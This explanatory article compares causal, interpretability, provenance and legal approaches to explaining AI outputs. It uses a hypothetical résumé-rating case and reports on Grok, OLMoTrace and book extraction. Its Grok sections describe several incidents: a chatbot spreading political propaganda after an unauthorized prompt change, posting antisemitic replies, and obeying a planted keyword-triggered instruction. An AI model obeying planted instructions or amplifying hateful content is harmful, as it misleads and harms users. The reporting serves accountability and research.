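# Explaining why an AI model gave an output: provenance, interpretability and fairness audits compared

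## What counts as a cause of a model's output

Explaining an AI model's output means working out what produced it. An engineer may want an explanation to fix a fault, and a rejected job applicant may want one to contest a decision the model contributed to. Researchers can trace the data the model learned from and the documents it read before answering. They can also edit the input to see whether the output changes, study the numbers the model computes along the way, or compare how different groups of people fare. These methods yield different kinds of evidence, and their users do not always mean the same thing by "cause".

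### How an output arises

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs text through the network, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training on sample answers and on ratings of answers makes the model better at following instructions. The weights normally stay fixed after training, and the model keeps no copy of its training text to consult, so that text affects an answer only through the weights.

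In use, the model receives a prompt containing the user's text, usually some standing instructions from the company that runs the system, and often documents retrieved by a search tool. The network uses the prompt and its weights to compute activations, which are intermediate numbers, layer by layer. It then uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The draw usually involves chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Something outside the model, such as a cut-off score or a person who reads the answer, may then turn the answer into a decision.

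Suppose an employer's language model rates an applicant's résumé 2 out of 5, and the applicant asks why. Real disputes resemble this hypothetical case. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action filed in January 2026, two job seekers allege that Eightfold, a software company, scores applicants from 0 to 5 for employers. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), they also allege that low-ranked candidates dropped out of consideration before a human saw their applications. Their complaint is about disclosure, not bias. Fortune (2026) reported that they say Eightfold gave applicants no way to view and correct the information about them. A separate lawsuit against Workday, another maker of hiring software, does concern bias, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported in June that the company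 must face it.

"Why 2 out of 5?" is also several questions. The applicant may want to know why the model tends to mark down résumés of this kind, which is a question about training and instructions, or what in this résumé mattered. An engineer might ask what happened inside the network between reading the résumé and producing the 2, and a lawyer might ask whether applicants of another sex or race would have fared better. These questions can all have true answers at once, and answering one doesn't answer the others. For example, it could be true that the training text often linked career breaks with unreliability, that this résumé has a two-year gap, that the gap activated an internal pattern that lowers ratings, and that women, who take more career breaks, get lower ratings on average.

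### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply them to research on how language models work internally. Their running example is refusal, where a chat model declines a harmful request. Here y is the outcome (1 if the model refuses, 0 if it complies) and h is the pattern of activations at some layer.

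Two things are associated if they vary together. To test for an association, a researcher collects many prompts, notes which ones the model refused, and checks whether the layer's activation pattern h helps predict refusal, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier part of the network could cause both the pattern and the refusal.

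An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing with the rest held fixed. The researcher overwrites the activations h at one point in the network with a chosen value h′, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the resulting probability of refusal, p(y | do(h = h′)), with the ordinary rate. The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than observed it. A difference supports the claim that changing the activations at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that this is the only refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may also produce refusals. Nor does it establish that the change would hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

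A counterfactual concerns one run that has already happened. For example, after a jailbreak prompt has led a model to give a harmful answer, a researcher might look for a change in the activations that would have made the model refuse that time. The result supports a claim about that run but not about any other prompt.

Evidence from one level does not establish a claim at the next. If résumés with career gaps get lower ratings across a thousand applications, that is an association. Deleting the gap from all of them and averaging the change in rating is an intervention. The applicant's question, whether *this* résumé would have got a 3 without the gap, is a counterfactual.

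Pearl's method for counterfactuals has three steps: infer the unrecorded circumstances of the case from what happened, change one thing, and recompute with those circumstances held fixed. Suppose the model gives this résumé a rating of 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and deleting the gap changes these to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. These probabilities show that the edit makes a 2 less likely, but the inference step is needed to estimate whether it would have changed this applicant's 2. Suppose also that the software chooses a rating by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, with the lowest numbers giving a 1 and the highest a 3. The original 2 then came from a number between 0.1 and 0.7. After the edit, any number above 0.5 gives a 3, so there is a one in three chance that this applicant would have got a 3. If the software recorded the number, we can determine whether the rating would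 have changed.

Papers differ on how hard counterfactuals are to obtain. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls them easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers can see and set every value in the computation. Joshi and colleagues, including Mueller, call counterfactual guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice. They object that activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, carries out only the middle step of the recipe. Much seems to depend on which "one thing" is changed. If it is a line of text or a particular set of activations, and the random draw is on record, running the model again answers the question. If it is a concept ("had the model not taken the applicant for unreliable"), researchers must first show which numbers represent that concept and what else should change with it, and they can't establish either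 by rerunning the model.

Researchers often word their claims at a higher causal level than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure is uncertain because it depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to causal levels. They grant that many writers use these verbs out of habit, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

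### But-for causes

US employment law has a definition of cause that also works well for models. A but-for cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a US Supreme Court case about employers who had fired workers for being gay or transgender, Justice Neil Gorsuch described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes." The Court ruled for the workers, reasoning that sex is a but-for cause when an employer fires a man for a trait it would have accepted in a woman.

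Events often have several but-for causes. In the Court's example, a car crash happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal a turn, and each failing is a but-for cause. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by pointing to another factor that contributed. Similarly, a career gap and a missing certificate can both be causes of the score of 2, if closing the gap or adding the certificate alone would have raised it.

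Before running the test, the tester has to choose what to replace the changed feature with. The tester could remove the employment gap from the résumé, fill it with a job or label it parental leave, and the model may respond differently to each. Changing race or sex requires a harder judgment about what the comparison should be, such as whether to change only the name or also the school, clubs and postcode that tend to go with it. The tester also has to specify which outcome to explain. If the employer rejects every résumé rated below 4, a feature that lowered the rating from 3 to 2 caused the rating but made no difference to the rejection.

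What counts as a cause also depends on whether the explanation is for a single output or a tendency. Suppose deleting career gaps from 1,000 résumés raises the average rating by 0.1. This could happen if 100 résumés gained a point and the rest stayed the same, or if 300 gained a point and 200 lost one. The average alone doesn't show how the change affected a particular applicant. A garbled date might also have lowered this one applicant's rating without showing up in any average. The same distinction arises in law. One of the precedents in *Bostock* concerned a company that refused to hire women with young children but favored women over men overall. The company lost because the statute protects individuals, so its favorable treatment of women as a group was no defense.

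### Causes that hide each other

The but-for test fails when several causes are each sufficient for an outcome, because removing any one of them changes nothing. Philosophers call this overdetermination. For example, if a lamp has two switches, either of which is enough to light it, and both are on, the lamp stays lit when either one is turned off. By the but-for test, neither switch is a cause of the light, which cannot be right.

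A résumé can easily have two flaws, such as a two-year gap and a missing license, that would each be enough for a 2. An investigator who deletes one line at a time will then report that neither mattered. Changing lines in combination can reveal their effect, but a résumé of 20 lines has more than a million subsets of lines. For network components, Mueller suggests a supplement that needs fewer tests: switching a component off where it is active and forcing it on where it is not. Applied to the résumé, that means adding the gap to an otherwise strong application as well as deleting it from the weak one. In 1991, Congress addressed the problem in law by allowing a worker to win by showing that a protected trait was a "motivating factor" in the decision, even where the trait fails the but-for test.

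Researchers have documented a case in neural networks that resembles the lamp, except that the second switch comes on only when the first goes off. When they disable one component of a language model, another that was previously idle takes over its work. When Mueller wrote in 2024, it was still unsettled whether the simple two-switch case occurs in large language models. Redundancy is common in these models, and engineers can remove many parts of a network with little loss in performance. But the effects of similar parts usually add up, so each part still makes some measurable difference. The blind spot exists in principle, but nobody had measured how large it was.

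A chain of causes can also fail the but-for test even when each link passes it. Mueller retells a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, yet it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder, since without it there would have been no danger. Mueller expects such failures to be normal in neural networks, except where all the information has to pass through a single bottleneck.

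The warning applies to anyone who combines results from different methods. Suppose that removing certain documents from the training data would weaken some internal pattern, and that suppressing this pattern would raise the applicant's rating. Removing the documents might still not raise the rating, because a model trained without them might give the same 2 in another way. To find out, someone has to remove the documents, retrain the model and check the rating.

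### When several explanations fit

Evidence can be of the right kind for a claim and still fit more than one explanation. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits. If every applicant from one postcode in the employer's files also went to the same school, no analysis of those files can show whether the model responds to the postcode or the school. Joshi and colleagues call the explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. New evidence shrinks the class only if it distinguishes between those explanations, as the model's outputs on a few invented résumés pairing that postcode with other schools would.

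Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many explanations can fit the internals of a single network. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every circuit, meaning every connected subset of its parts that might carry out the task. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behavior perfectly on their own. Each had on average 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. They also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where either could be running. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

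As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, presumably because it leaves less spare capacity, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these toy networks are far from a language model, but they ask anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

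*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports a related difficulty in actual language models. In its experiments, circuits built from large components recurred reliably from one example of a task to the next. Knocking out the recurring parts hurt accuracy more than knocking out a random set of the same size, so those parts do matter. But the circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same components, which makes it hard to call any of them the circuit *for* a task. Circuits built from single neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example.

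An engineer who wants to predict or adjust ratings can use any explanation that predicts well, and Méloux and colleagues consider this approach reasonable. A court needs a unique explanation if it has to decide whether the postcode or the school lowered a rating.

### Faithful explanations, and who is able to check them

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right. The easiest way to get a plausible explanation of the rating of 2 is to ask the model for one. The model will generate a few sentences about career gaps the same way it generated the rating, by drawing one token after another. Those sentences may describe the computation behind the rating, but this process doesn't guarantee that they do, so checking requires separate evidence.

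Explanations by researchers can fail in the same way, because a model may not use a property that can be read from its activations. Joshi and colleagues give the example of BERT, an older language model. A simple classifier can read the part of speech of each word from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, but that accuracy alone does not show that BERT uses parts of speech. Similar classifiers can also learn labels that researchers assigned at random, so part of the success may be due to the classifier. Other researchers erased one linguistic property at a time from BERT's activations and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. The size of the decline did not track how accurately a classifier had been able to read the property.

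The checks a person can run on a model depend on their access to it. Black-box access lets them send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them see the weights and activations, and usually change them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and that only someone with a magnet can tell apart. An employer who rents a model over the internet has black-box access, so they can test edited résumés but can't learn which internal patterns respond. The developer has white-box access and normally also holds the training data and logs, which white-box access alone does not include. The applicant has only a rating, or perhaps just a rejection.

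### Three techniques, three targets

Researchers who study a model's inputs, training data or internal components have mostly worked in separate communities with separate vocabularies. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that these communities have largely been applying the same methods to different objects. Each community tries to score how much individual input words, training examples or components contribute to an output, and most use one of three techniques to do so.

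| Technique | Applied to the input | Applied to the training data | Applied to internal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Delete a word and run the model again | Delete a document and train the model again | Switch off or overwrite a component and run the model again |
| Gradients | Calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each input value | Compare how a training example and the case in question would each push the weights | Calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation |
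| Linear approximation | Fit a weighted sum to the outputs for many edited inputs | Fit a weighted sum to the outputs of models trained on many subsets | Fit a weighted sum to the outputs with many sets of components switched off |

Perturbation is the most direct technique and often requires the most computation. Scoring every word of a résumé this way takes at least one run per word, which is manageable, but scoring every training document takes one full round of training per document, which is impractical for a large model. Gradients, which are slopes computed with calculus, avoid most of the reruns. Influence functions use them to estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a training example. Linear approximation replaces the model with a simple sum in which each part has a fixed weight. Some ideas apply to all three columns of the table. For example, Shapley values, a rule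 from game theory for dividing credit among contributors who act together, exist for words, training examples and neurons.

Because the three areas share techniques, they also share weaknesses. Deleting one item at a time fails when either of two items is enough to produce the output, as with the lamp with two switches. The items could be two lines of a résumé, two copies of a training document or two neurons. Gradients also fail in this case, because a small change to either item leaves the output the same. Zhang and colleagues also note that results in all three areas can vary between runs of the same method because of random choices made during each run.

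The targets still matter, because something that doesn't show up in one may show up in another. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the input scores for a prediction point to no sensitive feature, but an analysis of components finds neurons that encode a biased pattern. They concede that their scheme leaves out some methods even within the three areas. It also leaves out evidence that doesn't involve scoring parts, such as a log of which documents a hiring system retrieved or a count of how many men and women it passed.

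## Records of what a system was trained on and what it read

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of the data, instructions and software behind an output. For a hiring system, it includes a log of the documents the system retrieved. Investigators often start with such records because they can read them without experimenting on the model. Data lineage traces a dataset back through every step that changed it. Version histories record each change to code and instructions, and developers sometimes publish documentation of their training data. An access history records what a system read, who read or changed its data, instructions or weights, and when.

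### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a standard vocabulary for such records, including the terms entity, activity and agent. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent is a person, organization or program that bears some responsibility for an activity. Two versions of a file count as two entities, so a record can specify which version a program read.

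In an example from W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger named Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She looks up the chart's provenance and finds that Derek, who works for a chart company, combined a government dataset with a list of regions and drew the chart from the result. Betty now knows which files to check and whom to ask, but not yet whether there is an error.

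The W3C standard distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a paint that never reaches the canvas, the activity of painting used that paint, but the picture does not derive from it. The standard therefore treats a recorded chain of use and generation as necessary but not sufficient for derivation. The source must also have influenced the result, and the standard leaves open how to establish that. A record can include the claim that a rating derives from a certain document, but whoever wrote the claim needed grounds beyond the recorded chain.

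### The log behind one rating

Suppose the employer in the résumé case logged everything. The entries for the rating of 2 might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| March 2, 16:40 | A recruiter, identified by login, saves version 7 of the scoring instructions, which adds a line favoring continuous employment |
| March 9, 10:15:02 | The applicant uploads a PDF; a converter turns it into plain text, and the system stores both |
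| March 9, 10:15:04 | A search tool retrieves the job description and a note about the applicant's earlier application |
| March 9, 10:15:05 | The system sends the text, both documents and version 7 to the model, and logs the model's version number and the seed for its random draws |
| March 9, 10:15:07 | The model returns a 2 |
| March 9, 10:15:08 | A rule rejects the application because the rating is below 4 |

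Other records can show how a particular version of the model was trained. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each training run, so that an engineer can reconstruct how a model was made. An employer who rents the model will have the log above, but usually not these training records.

The log is most useful for ruling out explanations. By W3C's definition, an entity cannot affect an activity before the activity begins to use it, so a reference letter that arrived on March 10 did not lower a rating from March 9. If the converter dropped the page with the applicant's license, comparing the stored PDF with the stored text will show the omission, and the license on that page cannot have raised the rating. These inferences depend on a complete log and a correct clock.

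Anything that did reach the model may have affected its output. The note about the earlier application could have lowered the rating, or it may have had no effect. A citation in the output wouldn't show that the note mattered, since a model can cite a document that made no difference to its answer. Finding out requires a test that changes the input. The log allows that test on this applicant's own case because it holds the exact text, the model version and the seed.

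### Two changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. According to xAI's explanation, printed by VentureBeat, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt (its standing instructions) at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

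This is about as strong as a case based on records alone can be, since the change came just before the behavior and its content matched what Grok did. But xAI neither named the person nor published the wording, so outsiders had to trust its account. Grok's own reply blaming a "rogue employee" was generated text, not a record of what happened.

The July incident was harder to explain. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's statement, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had reactivated a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The change history therefore showed when the change was made and identified a possible cause, but that cause was a block of eleven instructions, including some as ordinary as replying in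 the language of the post.

To find out which of the eleven lines mattered, xAI ran ablations, which means removing part of a system and checking whether its behavior changes. It blamed three lines, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the line about tone made Grok go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing. The change history could not have singled out these three lines, because all eleven were added and removed together. xAI gave no figures from the ablations in its statement and did not specify whether it removed lines one at a time or in combination. If it removed them only one at a time, it could have missed a pair in which either line alone was enough to cause the behavior.

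Outsiders had been guessing from a less complete record. xAI had started publishing Grok's prompts after the May incident, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, picked out a published line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. In *No, Grok, No*, thezvi doubted that this line could explain Grok's behavior by itself and reported other suspected causes, including additional training and a larger edit two days earlier that had removed warnings about trusting posts on X. The published history did not include the lines that xAI eventually blamed.

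Users reported that Grok behaved normally in its private tab while the public account was misbehaving, which correctly suggested that the trouble lay in the instructions or context of the public version. The underlying model may still have contributed. Willison quotes Ian Bicking, another developer, who objects that a prompt tweak cannot push other companies' models into such behavior. If Bicking is right, Grok's training was also a but-for cause, alongside the three lines. Testing this would require giving the same lines to other models, not just removing them from Grok's prompt.

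### What Grok looked up

Grok 4, which xAI released that same week, showed a different problem. Fortune (2025) reported xAI's finding that when users asked the model for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. That meme came from the previous version's output. Grok 4 also sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions, and users could see these searches on screen. The searches show that the system looked for his posts, but testing whether his views changed a particular answer requires withholding the search results and asking again.

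Sometimes a text that a system read is so peculiar that there is little doubt it caused the output. In February 2025 Willison described a trick by Fabian Stelzer, who posted an instruction on X and tied it to an invented keyword. When a user put the keyword in a question, Grok 3 answered with a haiku praising an AI product called Glif. The post is the only plausible explanation for that haiku, and anyone could test it by asking with and without the keyword. A rating of 2 is not distinctive in this way, because hundreds of different inputs could have produced it.

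### From a training example back to the step that made it

Lineage records normally cover a dataset only up to the start of training. They can list every operation engineers performed on the data, but they don't show which ones matter for a bad prediction. Methods that score training examples don't account for the processing that produced those examples. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines lineage records with example scoring.

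A user starts from a suspicious prediction. PROXAI uses influence functions or a related method called TracIn to estimate which training examples affected it most, and returns the top few. It can also use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to rank the data's columns by their importance across many predictions. The user then traces these examples or columns back through a graph that extends W3C's vocabulary and covers individual rows and values. The path ends at the operation that produced the value, together with its code. The user can correct the operation and check whether the prediction improves.

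Suppose the employer had trained a small scoring model on a table of past applicants, and a cleaning step had filled in each missing end date with the start date. Long jobs with no end date would then appear to have lasted no time. For a low score, the tool might return several past applicants with zero-length jobs, and the graph would link those zeros to the cleaning step. The lineage alone would have listed this step among dozens of others.

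The path only suggests a cause, because it begins with an estimate of influence, and accurate lineage cannot correct a wrong estimate. Many cleaning steps also apply to every row, so they appear in the history of influential and irrelevant examples alike. Only the final check, after retraining, supports a causal claim.

### What the law requires

Most people affected by a model can't see any of these records unless a law requires someone to keep or publish them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), providers list the main datasets and, for scraped text, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content (5% or 1,000 domains for smaller companies). They don't have to list individual works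 or give the exact mix of sources. They also don't have to cover documents that a model retrieves while in use unless the model learns from them, although the Commission concedes that these documents may significantly influence outputs.

The summary is useful for showing that a source was in the training data, but it is weak evidence that a source was absent, because a provider can leave out 90% of domains. A small forum about hiring could easily be among them.

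The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) had found five published summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Enforcement began later, on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Voluntary documentation is often missing too. They also cite a study that found model cards, short documents describing a model, for only 44.2% of models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

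A separate part of the Act covers logging. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, to be capable of automatically recording events throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification, so a hiring system could comply without recording every entry in the log above. Providers must keep logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, gives the same minimum for organizations that use the systems.

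These logging rules do not apply yet. National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the start for hiring systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists a start date of August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

California's AB 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data since January 1, 2026. The amended text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35*, lists twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, any cleaning and its purpose, and the period of collection. That period can rule out a dataset as the source of an output, since a dataset that closed in 2023 contains nothing written in 2024. The law sets no penalties and leaves unclear how general a "high-level summary" may be,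 according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. xAI sued to block the law, and appealed after a federal judge refused a preliminary injunction on March 4 (PPC Land, 2026). In July, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reported that a ruling was likely later in the year.

### Indirect routes, missing entries and altered logs

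A complete record of a model's training data can still mislead, because developers often train one model on the outputs of another, a practice called distillation. Suppose an older model was trained on a hiring forum full of contempt for career gaps, and then wrote sample ratings used to train a newer model. The newer model's dataset would contain no pages from the forum, but the forum's attitudes could still have reached the model. Traits can pass between models even through data that looks unrelated to them. An investigator who finds no forum pages in the dataset can therefore rule out only direct training on the forum.

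The EU's disclosure template requires a provider to name any model on the market whose outputs it trained on, so an investigator can then check that model's training-data summary, if there is one. California's disclosure law only requires developers to say whether they used synthetic data.

A missing log entry is evidence that something didn't happen only if the system would have logged it, and xAI's public prompt history did not meet that condition in July 2025. Screenshots are even less reliable because, as thezvi warned, posts to Grok could carry invisible instructions, so a picture of a conversation might omit the text that produced the reply. Logs also tend to cover the software better than the people around it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) lists what current logs usually contain, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions, and argues that many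 serious failures lie in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. In the résumé case, a log might show that a recruiter approved the rejection at 10:40 but not whether the recruiter opened the résumé. If the applicant sues after seven months, the employer may already have lawfully deleted all the records.

The party that keeps a log often has a reason to change it. The W3C provenance standard lets a record have its own provenance, so an investigator can check who wrote an entry and when, but that second record also needs protection. A common safeguard is to store with each entry a digest, a short code computed from the entry and the previous digest. Editing an old entry changes every digest after it, so an outsider who holds a copy of the latest digest can detect the edit. This method can't detect an entry that was false when written or an event that nobody logged.

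## Matching outputs to training text

A dataset record can show that a hiring forum was among a model's sources, but not whether the forum contains the wording of a particular output. To check, an investigator can search the training text for pieces of that output. This requires the full text, which most developers keep private. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), however, publishes the training data of its OLMo models, and in April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches all of it.

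### How OLMoTrace works

The training data for one of these models, OLMo 2 32B, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Scanning all of it for every phrase in every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index that Ai2 built in advance. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes this index as a suffix array. A suffix is the text from some position to the end, so there are as many suffixes as tokens, and the index lists them all in sorted order, like words in a dictionary. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other in the index, and software can find them in about 40 steps by repeatedly halving the range it searches.

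The tool processes an answer in five steps:

1. From each token of the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. It does this by looking up the whole rest of the answer. That text is usually not in the data, but one of the two entries next to where it would have been shares the longest possible opening with it. The tool drops runs that lie inside longer ones, and a run can't continue past a period or a line break.
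2. It scores each run by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. It keeps the runs with the lowest scores, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. These tend to be long and to contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each run, picking ten at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping runs into a single highlight, and excerpts from the same document into a single entry.
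5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The search query is the user's question plus the whole answer.

In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, grade the documents for relevance, after checking that its grades mostly agreed with a person's. It judged the top-ranked document to be on the right topic in 63% of the conversations, and too general or about something else in the rest.

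### A false cutoff date

OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its main training data ended in December 2022. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, reports that OLMoTrace matched the false date to post-training examples, which train a model to respond to users. Ai2 then removed text containing cutoff dates from the post-training data of the larger 32B model.

The match is good evidence that the model learned the date from these examples, because the date is specific and wrong for this model, and because post-training directly trains a model to imitate such examples. Still, Liu writes only that the model "may have learned" the date from them. Confirming this would require training a second 13B model without those examples. The 32B model is a poor substitute because it also differs in size.

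### Later additions and known failures

In November 2025 Ai2 extended OLMoTrace to a new family of models, including the reasoning text they write before answering (Ai2, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, tried it by asking for a conference biography of himself. The model wrongly described him as a co-founder of co:here and an Anthropic employee, and OLMoTrace explained neither error. It matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone called Matt Hall. Willison said none of the highlighted documents looked relevant.

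*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes SimpleTrace, a reimplementation that labels whether a document contains the whole output or only part of it. The paper also points out that OLMoTrace's merging step can highlight text that appears in no document. For example, if one page contains "left the firm after a dispute" and another contains "after a dispute over unpaid wages", OLMoTrace could highlight "left the firm after a dispute over unpaid wages" as a single match.

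Small edits also disrupt exact matching. Renaming the variables in code doesn't change what it does, but it breaks the match at every new name. In tests on renamed code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a 100-point measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source.

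### Why a match is only an association

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output. To see why, suppose the employer's model had public training data and wrote two sentences under the applicant's 2:

- "The candidate has two years of relevant experience."
- "Long gaps are where ambition goes to hibernate."

Each sentence has eight words. Suppose that a common word makes up 1 in 200 words of the training data, and that "gaps", "ambition" and "hibernate" each make up 1 in 200,000. The first sentence then scores (1/200)⁸, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. The second scores a billion times lower, so OLMoTrace would give it priority. The scores are useful for ranking, but they are not the odds of a chance match. If they were, we would expect to find the first sentence about 0.000002 times in 4.6 trillion words. But people write sentences like it constantly, because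 they don't choose each word independently.

Suppose the first sentence appears in 40,000 documents, of which OLMoTrace shows ten at random. Deleting those ten would leave 39,990, and the model could probably have composed the sentence without ever having seen it, so the output is again heavily overdetermined.

Suppose the second sentence appears in only one document, a recruiter's blog post. The model probably learned it there, or from a copy with a word changed, which an exact search would miss. But that explains only the wording. Without the blog post, the model might still have given a 2 but worded its comment differently.

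The rating itself is a single token that appears throughout the training data, so text matching can't trace it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a similar problem when it applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2 32B. Of the matched tokens, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision, which is usually the part that someone wants explained. Some of this gap is presumably because decisions are short.

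The documents that did lower the rating may share no long phrase with the output. Thousands of differently worded forum posts could have trained the model to mark down career gaps. A similarity search would find more of these posts than a search for exact wording, but it can also identify the wrong source. Researchers have measured this error for image models. Tools that estimate influence, such as TrackStar, can rank documents quite differently from a text search.

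### Memorized books

A match is much stronger evidence of memorization when the text is long and distinctive. A model has memorized a passage if someone can reconstruct the passage from the model. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage, which doesn't require access to the training data.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that several developers had used for training. They took 100 tokens of a book, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability p that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved forward ten characters and repeated this until the end of the book. The probability is a product,

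p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the correct token given all the text before it. Such products shrink quickly: a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, or one success per thousand attempts. This requires an average of about 87% per token.

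Most models had memorized little of most books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but the share varied widely between books. Extracted passages covered about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49% of *The Alchemist* and less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta. Coverage also depended on prompt length, rising for *Beloved* from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Starting from the first few words of *Harry Potter*, the researchers got Llama to regenerate almost the entire book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

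Companies' hosted chatbots can also reproduce training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports near-verbatim extraction of two whole books, *Harry Potter* and *1984*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The study covered only fourteen books, so its results don't show how common such extraction is.

### Why long reproductions are strong evidence

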